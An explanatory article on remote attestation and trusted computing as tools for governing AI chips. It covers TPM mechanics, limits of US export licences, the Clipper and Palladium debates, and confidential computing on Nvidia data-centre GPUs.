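# Trusted computing and remote attestation in the governance of AI chips: the debate and its relation to export controls

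## How a chip proves its identity, and what an export licence cannot see

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware and software it is running. The computer sends a report signed with a secret key inside one of its chips, and the distant party, called the verifier, decides whether to accept it. Remote attestation is part of trusted computing, a family of techniques that the computer industry developed in response to the malicious software of the late 1990s. Since about 2020, researchers and legislators have proposed using it to check what AI chips compute, who uses them and which country they are in. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, and most are designed by the US company Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable of these chips to China since October 2022. Its main instrument is the export licence, which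 gives officials little information about a chip once the seller has shipped it.

### A signed report from inside the machine

A program cannot reliably verify that the computer it runs on is trustworthy, because malicious software with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off and hide. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) gives this as the reason for keeping the record of a computer's software outside its main memory. Most business PCs keep it in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records measurements of the software a computer starts. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification, wanted the chip to add a dollar or less to the price of a PC. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can carry out the same kind of remote attestation with their own circuits.

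The exchange rests on standard cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the federal standards institute NIST, is the US government's specification of such functions. NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that gives a chosen digest, or two files that give the same one. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, in this case the chip maker's statement that the key belongs to a chip it made.

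The maker gives a chip its identity in the factory. It copies a private key into the chip, or has the chip generate one that never leaves it, and then signs a certificate for the matching public key. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues compare the two methods in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general description of attestation from the body that standardises internet protocols. A key copied in from outside has to exist unencrypted at some point in the factory, so the maker must guard the room or equipment where that happens. Generating the key on the chip removes this problem, but the maker must still prevent attackers from getting their own public keys certified.

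That key and the small amount of circuitry and code around it form the root of trust, on which every later proof depends. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". Because no outside test can show that a root works as it should, a verifier relies on the maker's certificate, the judgment of experts who have examined the design, and the maker's reputation.

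When the machine starts, the first code to run is a small block that nobody should be able to overwrite. It hashes the next piece of software before handing over control, and the digest is that software's measurement. The next piece measures the one after it, and so on through the firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), the bootloader and the operating system. Each measurement goes into a register inside the security chip. Software cannot set this register directly. It can only extend it, by the rule

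**new value = hash(old value, measurement)**

Each value is used to compute the next, so the final value depends on all the measurements and their order. Because the hash cannot be reversed, nobody can remove a measurement, as Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Malicious firmware is measured into the register before its first instruction runs, so it cannot remove its own measurement once it is running.

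The TPM records a machine's state but does not restrict it. The Trusted Computing Group's specification allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and leaves the response to someone else. With Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, the firmware instead checks the bootloader's signature before running it. Proposals for AI chips divide in the same way, between chips that report their state and chips that can block their own operation.

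To check a machine, the verifier sends it a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The chip hashes the register value together with the nonce and signs the result. The verifier then checks the maker's certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the register value with those that known software produces. These reference values usually come from the manufacturer. Often there are too many legitimate combinations of software to list every final value, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log, confirms that it ends at the signed value, and judges each entry.

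If an owner could get the chip to sign any text, the owner could have it sign a forged report. To prevent this, a TPM's attestation key signs only digests that the chip computed itself, and the chip does not use the key to sign outside data that begins with the header reserved for genuine reports.

### One exchange in small numbers

A toy hash simple enough to compute by hand combines *a* and *b* by squaring 7*a* + *b* and keeping the last three digits. The register starts at 000. The approved firmware has the measurement 412, and the driver that loads after it has 275. For the firmware, 7 × 000 + 412 = 412, whose square is 169,744, so the register becomes 744. For the driver, 7 × 744 + 275 = 5,483, whose square is 30,063,289, so the register ends at 289. The verifier holds 289 as its reference value and sends the nonce 516.

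| | Approved firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the firmware | 412 | 413 |
| Register after the firmware | 744 | 569 |
| Measurement of the driver | 275 | 275 |
| Register after the driver | 289 | 564 |
| Digest the chip signs for nonce 516 | 521 | 296 |

With the approved firmware, the verifier computes 521 from its own reference value and nonce, and the chip's signature matches. With the altered firmware, the machine can truthfully report its register as 564, which is not a reference value, or its software can falsely report 289. If it reports 289, the verifier checks for a signature on 521 but finds that the chip signed 296.

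Suppose the owner saves Monday's good reply, installs the altered firmware overnight and sends the saved reply on Tuesday. Tuesday's nonce is 830, so a valid reply needs a signature on 609. The saved signature is on 521, so the verifier rejects it.

Under the toy rule, an owner with altered firmware can bring the register back from 569 to 289 by feeding it an invented measurement, and a minute's arithmetic shows that 034 works. With a secure hash, nobody has a feasible way to find such a measurement. The register's security therefore depends on the hash, which can become insecure while the hardware that contains it is still in use. TPM 1.2 had SHA-1 built in, which was designed so that finding two messages with the same digest would take at least 2^80 computations. By 2013, Osborn and Challener put the estimate at about 2^61.5, several hundred thousand times fewer. TPM 2.0 allows makers to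 change the algorithm, and the Trusted Computing Group still revises the specification. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, of March 2026, as the latest.

### What a valid reply leaves open

A matching register identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that trusted suppliers sometimes ship code with security holes, so a verifier also needs an up-to-date list of versions that their makers have withdrawn. Because the register records only what the machine loaded, an attacker can exploit a flaw in a running program without changing the register. The register contains nothing about an AI model or its training data unless someone has extended the chain of measurements to include them.

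A signature also doesn't prove that the key is still only in the chip. Anyone who has copied the key can sign any register value, for any nonce, from any computer, and the reply will look genuine. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range of defences, from the sturdy casing of a Bluetooth speaker to hardware that withstands attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or read secrets from its radio emissions. The protection a device needs depends on who might attack it. An employer who checks laptops for malware mostly worries about attackers on the network, while a government that checks exported chips has to plan for an attacker who owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

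The exchange also contains no information about the chip's location, so the same chip gives the same reply in Virginia or in Shenzhen. A machine that would fail the check might forward the nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere and pass off the answer as its own. Birkholz and colleagues require that a verifier be able to tie a report to the particular machine it describes. Some proposals would add timing to attestation, because the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be.

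### What an export licence records

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rules bar a range of exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, unless the parties have a BIS licence or qualify for an exception.

Licensing is mostly an examination of documents. Officials consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence they have, according to *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations on the procedure as of March 2026. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. An agency that receives it has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS must resolve it or refer it to the President within 90 days, though time spent on some steps doesn't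 count. One such step is the pre-licence check, in which the US government tries to establish who the recipient is and whether the application is true. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account in their decision.

The licence covers the items, end uses and parties named in the application, and BIS relies on the applicant's declarations when granting it. A false statement makes the licence void from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. This gives BIS real power over companies that fear US law, but voiding a licence does not bring back a shipment. The licence record can also become outdated without anyone breaking the law. If the buyer or final recipient moves to another address in the same country, by default no one has to notify BIS. After delivery, officials depend on records kept by exporters and customers, and on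 visits, which show only what was in a building on the day of the visit.

Diversion is the movement of a legally exported product to a forbidden place or user. Suppose a company in a permitted country orders two hundred servers, receives them at the address on the licence and six months later sells them to a dealer, who repacks them for a forbidden destination. Every statement in the application may have been true when the company made it, because the breach came later, in a sale between two foreign firms. BIS would learn of that sale only through an informant, an inspection or a chance find at customs. In a cruder version, the first company exists only to place the order.

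A chip can also change users without moving. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who use AI chips more often rent them from a cloud provider than own them. An inspector could find every server in its rack while a customer on another continent trains a model on those servers.

### Why hardware attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the fullest case for compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling access to computing hardware or monitoring its use. AI systems are built from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. They report that the compute behind notable systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years, and that developers bought it because more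 compute had reliably produced more capable models. They also argue that compute is the easiest of the three inputs to govern.

A large AI supercomputer is detectable because of its size and power use. In early 2024, a leading one consisted of tens of thousands of chips in a building the size of several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts for each unit of eight chips. A load that large shows up in permits and power contracts.

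Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. A published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that TPMs later used for their keys. Compute is quantifiable too, because officials can count chips and compare their operations per second, memory and communication speed, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of engineering talent.

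The paper adds a narrow supply chain to these properties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip, so a single company would sign the attestation certificates for most of the chips that a government wanted to check.

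Large data centres are easier to detect than the chips themselves. A satellite can find a hall that draws 25 megawatts but not a crate of servers in a warehouse, and diverted chips travel in crates. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial plants, and that locating one does not reveal which models run there. To reveal that, the owner would have to monitor the machines and report on them, which would reduce privacy. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised systems are dangerous even with little compute, that training might spread over many smaller sites, and that controls themselves give people a reason to smuggle. They disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

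Export controls had already affected trusted computing once, in a small way. When engineers were designing TPM 1.2, US law required record-keeping from exporters of chips that perform symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. PC makers could not have handled the paperwork, so the designers built everything on RSA, which made some of the engineering awkward. Osborn and Challener reported in 2013 that Russia banned TPMs and that China, which required Chinese algorithms in commercial products, had produced its own version of the specification.

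Attestation could supply some of what the licence file lacks: an identity certified by the maker and a fresh response from the chip months after the sale. But Osborn and Challener explain it with the example of a company that checks its own laptops before letting them onto its network, so the owner is also the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues include harder cases, such as a manufacturer that releases its machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation and counts the customer among the possible attackers. They note that in many uses the owner must not be able to extract or modify the keys.

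An export check would resemble that harder case, because the verifier would be a government, or a manufacturer acting on its behalf, and the party under suspicion would be the chip's owner. The owner also controls the chip's power and network connection. A TPM responds only to commands from software on its host, so an owner with something to hide can leave the challenge unanswered. A laptop that doesn't answer loses its connection to a company network, but a buyer who has already paid for and received a chip loses nothing by not answering, unless the law or the hardware imposes a consequence.

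However, a unique key can threaten privacy because it lets observers link records of a user's activity. The Trusted Computing Group therefore encourages separate keys for separate purposes, and some schemes have a device prove only that it belongs to a large group. A licensing office would want to know exactly which chip was responding, but a chip that can identify itself to that office can also identify itself to other verifiers. This raises the questions of whether a chip can report on its owner to someone else and whether it should.

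## 1993 to 2012: the dispute over trusted computing in personal computers

The US government raised these questions in April 1993, when it proposed a chip for encrypting telephone calls and planned to keep a copy of every chip's key. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that in 1992 AT&T, his employer, had announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls so well that police could not listen in even with a warrant. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that allowed wiretaps. AT&T built it into a new model and recalled the old one, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices at over $1,000 each.

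### The Clipper chip

The replacement was the Clipper chip. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the scheme as voluntary and said it gave the police no new powers. Each chip had its own secret key, and two separate bodies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent, along with the encrypted speech, a short field containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's secret key. Agents with a court order could read the serial number, collect the two halves and recover the call key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field that it accepted as valid.

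Blaze tested that safeguard on a card that the NSA had given him. The receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not verify that the field contained the call key. It could only test a checksum, which was so short that a user could find, by trial and error, a field that passed the test but was useless to a wiretapper. The *New York Times* reported his finding on its front page in 1994. NIST (1994) answered that key escrow still met its basic objective, secure calls that the police could lawfully tap, and that nobody had to use it. The police could still tap customers who used the telephone as AT&T sold it, but a drug dealer with a competent programmer could have evaded them.

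Clipper faded away over the next few years, and Blaze thinks that a sounder design would have failed too. The database of keys would have attracted spies and thieves who wanted to listen in. Software could by then encrypt at almost no cost, whereas Clipper required a special chip. The government's main leverage was export law, which treated encryption as a munition, and officials made clear that they would never license a product they could not break. Blaze remembers Clipper products as freely exportable, but the White House had promised only case-by-case review, with licences likely for US companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad. By the end of the decade officials had relaxed the export rules and abandoned escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was the industry's complaint that escrow would hold back the growth of US technology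 companies in world markets. The complaint was plausible, since foreign buyers had an obvious reason to avoid a telephone if the US government held the key.

### The serial number in the Pentium III

Intel's Pentium III processor, launched in 1999, contained a unique serial number that software could read. Intel's Howard High wrote in a March 1999 briefing for PC makers, *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High, 2000), that the number was meant to help companies keep track of their computers and to give online shops an extra check alongside a password.

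Privacy groups thought the number could be used to track people across the internet. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in the group's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, compared it to a Social Security number, which works as a common identifier because Americans have to give it to so many organisations. Campaigners called for a boycott and changed Intel's advertising logo to read "Big Brother Inside". Some of the alarm came from a press report, repeated by the ACLU, that the computer would automatically send out its number whenever it was online. High denied this. A website had to send a program to the PC to read the number, and because Intel had changed the default to off, the program would find it only if the user had switched the feature on.

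The off switch was software, though, and the German magazine *c't* claimed that a program could turn the number back on. High disputed that, but he conceded that some PCs reset the processor when they woke from sleep, re-enabling the number until Intel's utility, which checked every 15 seconds, turned it off again.

In *Intel's Processor ID*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that the number would not even work as identification. He pointed out that an identity card works if the merchant can examine it and check that it is not forged, but a website could not examine a processor. It received the number from software on the customer's machine, and a customer who controlled that software could send any number. The Pentium III had no private key with which to sign a reply to a nonce, so the number was useful mainly for identifying honest customers.

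In April 2000, *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* (McCullagh, 2000) cited a source inside Intel who said that the next processor would have no serial number, and reported that Intel hoped to avoid another privacy campaign. Intel confirmed the decision a week later but denied that privacy was a factor, according to The Register (2000), which also attributed the decision to software firms' lack of interest. High's briefing gives the denial some support, since Intel was receiving a hundred or more queries a day about the serial number, compared with thousands a day in 1994 about a calculation flaw in the original Pentium. But few programs used the serial number, so keeping it was hardly worth even a small boycott.

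Intel kept to its larger plan. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* summarises the company's 1999 programme for a "Trusted, Connected PC", in which the serial number would identify the machine and more security hardware would follow in 2000.

### The alliance and Palladium

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999. The Trusted Computing Group succeeded it in April 2003. The alliance specified the security chip that became the TPM. The chip records and signs measurements. It can also seal a file or key, which means encrypting it and decrypting it only if the chip's register holds the same value as at sealing. A PC that starts with different software therefore cannot open the sealed data.

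Microsoft's own, more ambitious project began in 1997 as a way to protect films and music on PCs. The company made it public in June 2002 under the code name Palladium and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base seven months later. Windows would run as before, while a small second operating system, the Nexus, ran protected programs beside it. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen 2003) lists the hardware this needed: sealed storage, remote attestation, curtained memory that even Windows could not read, and protected paths from the keyboard and to the screen. Remote attestation would then report on a particular protected program as well as on the machine's start-up.

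*'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), by the Cambridge University security engineer Ross Anderson, explains the intended use with the example of a customer who requests *Snow White* from Disney's server. The security chip proves to the server that the customer's PC is running an approved media player and that no other program can read the player's memory. The server sends the film in encrypted form, and the chip releases the key only to that player, for as long as the machine stays in the approved state. Disney could also attach conditions, such as charging a dollar for each viewing or restricting the film to customers in certain parts of the world. Disney is the verifier and the customer is the party it distrusts, so Disney withholds the film if the customer's PC fails the check.

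### Control, lock-in and deletion

Anderson had published a first, shorter version, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), in the month that Microsoft unveiled Palladium. He mainly argued that trusted computing would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. The software company would set the rules on its own server, and the chip would release keys only to a program that obeyed them. He often pointed out that the US Defense Department calls a component "trusted" if it can break the security policy. In that sense, people trust a doctor with their medical records because the doctor could leak them.

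Anderson expected software companies to use this control mainly to keep their customers. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office had to install a rival program, train its staff and convert its files. Once it held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each client before it could move them. Anderson cited economists who estimated that a software company was worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor, so making switching more expensive would make Microsoft more valuable. European law allowed competitors to reverse-engineer file formats, but he noted that it didn't guarantee they would succeed, and they would fail without the keys.

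The same machinery could also delete files. Media companies wanted players that would block pirated songs by checking a downloaded blacklist. Anderson thought the lists would gradually grow, from an image of child abuse that the police wanted removed, to a document in a libel case, to everything a dissident had ever written. He was guessing how courts and governments would behave, and the chip's specification did not require such lists.

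He also thought trusted computing had strategic implications. At a symposium in Berlin, he imagined a US president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He admitted that he was exaggerating slightly. China later wrote its own TPM specification, but it did so to suit its rules on encryption.

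Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". His main objection, in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), was that the computer would contain keys kept secret from its owner. Programs would keep downloading new rules, so the terms a buyer had studied and accepted could change once he depended on the product. Stallman also feared that free operating systems, which anyone may modify, would not run at all if a company had to authorise each version. He granted that supporters' claims about useful applications were often correct, but thought them unimportant beside the loss of control. He wanted users to refuse the technology together, since a person deciding alone would give in as soon as colleagues began to send documents that only an approved machine could open.

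Schoen, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was more sympathetic to the engineering. He wrote that the new PCs would still run old software, that neither project had a built-in means of spying on users, and that three of Microsoft's four features were mostly good for security. He focused on the fourth, attestation. In 2003 a website had no reliable way to learn what software a visitor was using, and Schoen regarded this as a protection for users. When some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, customers set their own browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Users did the same when Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away rival browsers. The free file server Samba worked with Windows PCs because they could not distinguish it from a Windows server. With routine attestation, software could no longer pass as another program in any of these cases.

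Schoen also repeated a concern of the cryptographer Rüdiger Weis that buyers could not check whether a maker had built the chip as specified, and that a maliciously designed chip could leak secrets inside its attestations. Chinese officials raised a similar concern in 2025 when they questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its AI chips.

### What the defenders answered

David Safford, who worked on the chip at IBM Research, replied in October 2002 to the first version of Anderson's questions and to two other critics. Speaking for himself in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) accused them of lumping together the alliance's chip, Microsoft's Palladium and digital rights management (DRM), the software that restricts what people may do with films and music. He thought DRM was stupid and did not want to defend it. But he argued that the chip could make any program, good or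 bad, more secure, and he compared attacking it to trying to ban encryption because terrorists might use it.

Several of Safford's corrections were factual. Anderson had written that the chip took charge of the PC at start-up and checked its parts against approved lists. Safford, who had one running under both Windows and Linux, answered that the chip executed nothing and only replied to requests, and that the specification contained no such lists. Anderson's 2003 text describes the chip as a passive monitor. The text still includes the approved hardware list and the check for revoked serial numbers, but now assigns both to Microsoft's Nexus. Safford was therefore largely right about the chip, and the argument moved to software that Microsoft had not yet released.

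Safford replied that the designers had meant to protect the user's data from attacks over the network and had deliberately left resistance to physical tampering out of the chip's security goals. The machine's owner might therefore extract the chip's secrets by measuring its power consumption or radio emissions. He offered this as evidence that the designers had not intended the chip for DRM, which has to work against the person holding the machine. This was a fair point about the chips of 2002, but it is less reassuring about the design, because a manufacturer could later put the same functions in a more tamper-resistant package, and Anderson predicted that they would move into the main processor.

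Defenders also stressed that attestation was voluntary. The owner could switch the chip off, or unplug it in IBM's version, and could decline any individual request. Anderson and Schoen answered that a right to refuse is worth little when banks, employers and film shops all require attestation. Its value depends on how many services require it, and in 2003 almost none did. Anderson reports a milder defence by Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham said there are things a user should not be able to alter, such as the odometer of a car he is about to sell.

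### Letting the owner lie

Schoen proposed a compromise called Owner Override. An owner who was physically at the computer could have the chip sign an attestation naming any software she chose. A virus could not do this because it could not prove that it was a person at the machine. A bank would therefore still learn if someone had altered a customer's software without her knowledge, but would no longer learn of changes she had made on purpose. An employer that owned its staff's computers would hold the override and could still enforce its rules.

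In the toy machine with altered firmware, the register correctly reads 564, but the verifier expects 289 and has sent the nonce 516. The owner invokes the override and names the approved software. The chip then hashes 289 with 516 and signs the result, 521, which is the digest the verifier expects. Because the key is genuine and the nonce is fresh, no further examination of the reply will reveal the altered firmware.

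Suppose that a verifier challenges a hundred machines and that ten owners have altered their firmware and want to hide it. Ninety machines pass without the override, but all hundred pass with it, because those ten owners have a reason to use it. The verifier then can't rely on a passing reply from any owner who might want to deceive it. A law against using the override would do little to help, since the authorities would need another way to detect its use.

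Schoen openly accepted this drawback. With the override, no one could send data to an adversary's computer and still control what the adversary did with it. Operators of online games could not use attestation to stop cheating, and projects that spread a calculation over strangers' PCs could not use it to protect their results. He thought keeping control with the owner mattered more. The members of the Trusted Computing Group disagreed and declined to adopt the override. Export control that relies on attestation cannot allow an override, because the chip's owner is the party the government is checking.

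### Hiding which chip is speaking

The consortium did more to address privacy. Every chip has a permanent key pair, the endorsement key, and reports signed with it would be easy to link. The first remedy was an intermediary, the privacy certification authority, which checked the endorsement key once and then certified a new key for use with outsiders. Safford noted that users could choose the authority and use a different one for each identity. But the authority could still link the new key to the chip, so users would have had to trust it to be honest, secure and willing to resist anyone who asked for its records.

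In 2004, Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of Hewlett-Packard published a way around this called Direct Anonymous Attestation, which TPM 1.2 included. The chip chooses a secret number. An issuer, which may be the chip's maker, confirms from the endorsement key that the chip is genuine and then signs the number without seeing it. Later the chip gives a verifier a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a number signed by the issuer. The proof reveals nothing else, not even the number or the signature, so the verifier and the issuer cannot tell which chip it was even if they pool their records.

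The chip also sends a pseudonym, which it computes by raising a base number to the power of its secret and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. With the prime 23 and the secret 6, base 2 gives 2^6 = 64, which leaves 18, and base 3 gives 3^6 = 729, which leaves 16. A shop that always uses base 2 sees 18 at every visit and recognises a returning machine, while a bank that uses base 3 sees 16 and cannot match it to the shop's record. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has a feasible way to compute the secret from the pseudonym. If the chip picks a new base for each visit, the shop cannot link two visits either.

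The pseudonym also gives some protection against stolen secrets. If someone extracts the number 6 from a chip and publishes it, every verifier can compute the pseudonym that 6 would produce and reject it. A thief who keeps the number private is harder to catch. A verifier with a fixed base may notice the same pseudonym coming from too many machines, but it would not notice this if the base kept changing.

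So the verifier learns that a genuine chip signed these measurements, but not which one. This resolves Steinhardt's complaint about a number that follows people from site to site, but it does not help Schoen's bank customer. The measurements still show which browser she uses, and the bank can still turn her away if it does not accept that browser.

### What reached the desktop

Palladium never shipped as planned. Microsoft announced a redesign in 2004, after customers and software companies said they did not want to rewrite their programs to benefit from it. Windows Vista, which was meant to include Palladium, included only one substantial part of it, the disk encryption program BitLocker. The customers' and software companies' objections were practical, and it is hard to tell how much Palladium's critics contributed to the outcome.

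BitLocker can have the TPM seal the disk's key to the measurements of a normal start-up. If a thief starts a stolen laptop from another disk, or malware has changed the bootloader, the register ends at a different value and the chip withholds the key. No report leaves the machine. An owner who has changed the firmware on purpose can override the check with a recovery key, much as Schoen wanted. The US Defense Department began to require TPMs in nearly all its new computers in 2007. By 2012 most new PCs had one, and Windows 8, released that year, could record a full set of start-up measurements for an employer's server to inspect.

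Attestation to strangers hardly developed on PCs. It needs someone to certify that a chip is genuine, and Safford had mentioned that IBM never recorded the endorsement keys of the chips it sold, because no customer had asked. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman concluded that the TPM had been a total failure as a platform for DRM, that its remaining uses were innocent, and that there was no immediate reason to leave it out of a computer. He retracted this in 2022. He wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation, and that Google was already running a service to verify that Android phones had an official version of the system. Some banking apps had stopped working on GrapheneOS, a modified Android, and its users could not regain access by pretending to run another system.

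## 2013 to 2026: attestation in server processors and AI chips

Remote attestation eventually found a market among cloud customers who distrust the company that runs their computers. If a hospital rents a server to analyse patient scans, the server's administrators can normally read the scans in its memory. Encryption protects the scans on the network and on the disk, but the processor has to decrypt them to analyse them. Chip makers responded with the trusted execution environment, which they market as confidential computing. It is a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software.

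Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A hospital, for example, requests an attestation report from the machine before uploading scans. If the report lists software the hospital doesn't recognise, the hospital keeps its data and the provider loses the business, so the provider wants to pass the check.

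### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel described its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2013. SGX isolates part of a program, called an enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. An enclave's attestation report contains a digest of its initial code and data, the identity of the developer who signed it, version numbers, and a short field that the enclave can fill with a nonce or a public key.

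AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) instead protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer typically rents. Customers can move existing programs into it without splitting them in two. The first version encrypted the virtual machine's memory, and the next, SEV-ES, also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the hypervisor, the operator's program that runs the virtual machines, could still rearrange encrypted memory or put back old data. SEV-SNP, introduced with the EPYC server processors code-named Milan, added a table that records the owner of each page of memory. An SEV-SNP attestation report gives the virtual machine's configuration, a measurement of its initial memory and the version of the processor's security firmware.

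Intel's equivalent for virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). A TDX report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents and the values of four registers that software extends as it loads, much as in a TPM.

### How an Nvidia GPU proves what it is

Nvidia brought confidential computing to AI chips with the H100, the main data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation. The GPU relies on a virtual machine protected by SEV or TDX on the server's main processor to set it up, agree encryption keys with it and send it work.

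*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the system from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's code and the messages between the driver and an H100, because Nvidia has published only an outline. Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the GPU can access it. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each stage of its firmware. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. The GPU uses the first key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

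A verifier program in the customer's virtual machine first collects a chain of five certificates covering the attestation key, the individual GPU, the authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and Nvidia itself. Three come from the driver, which an attacker might have altered, so the program replaces Nvidia's root certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.

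The program then requests the report, which holds 64 records, each including the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware, which lets the program download the matching reference manifests. These are signed files in which Nvidia lists the expected hashes for each version. If any hash does not match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the customer can set the GPU to accept work.

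Customers can also have Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service make the comparison. Nvidia says this cloud service checks the evidence and returns a signed token. Intel's own service, Intel Trust Authority, verifies the TDX report from the main processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and puts both results in one signed token (Intel 2026). A request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel's sample result for two Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, lists each chip's model, unique identifier and software versions. It also records whether the nonce matched, whether the certificates were valid and whether debugging was off. It has no entry for a chip's location or the AI model it is running.

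Nvidia certifies the keys, supplies the reference values and usually checks the evidence. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token for the combined check. Intel offers a local verifier, which still gets its manifests and revocation data from Nvidia. The manifests are public, and an IETF page shows how to query the server for them, so a government could build its own verifier, but it could not certify a GPU that Nvidia had not certified.

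The privacy notice for the manifest service says that Nvidia collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. Customers who check that a cloud provider is honest therefore also tell Nvidia which GPUs are in use and which network address the request came from. Export officials would want such a list, but it would not include GPUs that are never attested, and operators can easily disguise their IP addresses.

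### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

Hopper encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU but, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), not the GPU's memory or the traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A customer with several H100s could route traffic between them through the protected virtual machine, which was slow. The other option was a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one customer takes the whole attached group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private.

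*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic and how the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain is verified. *Confidential LLM Inference* also lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, but that claim was not based on a test because no cloud provider yet offered a B100 in confidential mode.

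An operator can now divide a Blackwell server among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs that share the same switch. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested this on a B300 server and found that the customer can verify that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but not the operator's program that manages the switch or the routing tables it has loaded. This is a limited concern for a bank's data, but it would matter more to a regulator who wanted to know how many GPUs had worked together on one training run, because individual reports do not prove how the GPUs were connected.

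Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, also supports GPU attestation. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers signed reports from the NVLink 6 switch and several network cards, including the ConnectX-9. These reports can identify a switch's firmware, but that does not verify its routing tables. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, although the H100, a Hopper chip, can produce reports through other software.

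Confidential mode is optional. On Hopper, it slowed work that moved a lot of data between processor and GPU, though AI models that mainly computed ran at close to normal speed. An operator whose customers don't ask for the mode therefore has a reason to leave it off.

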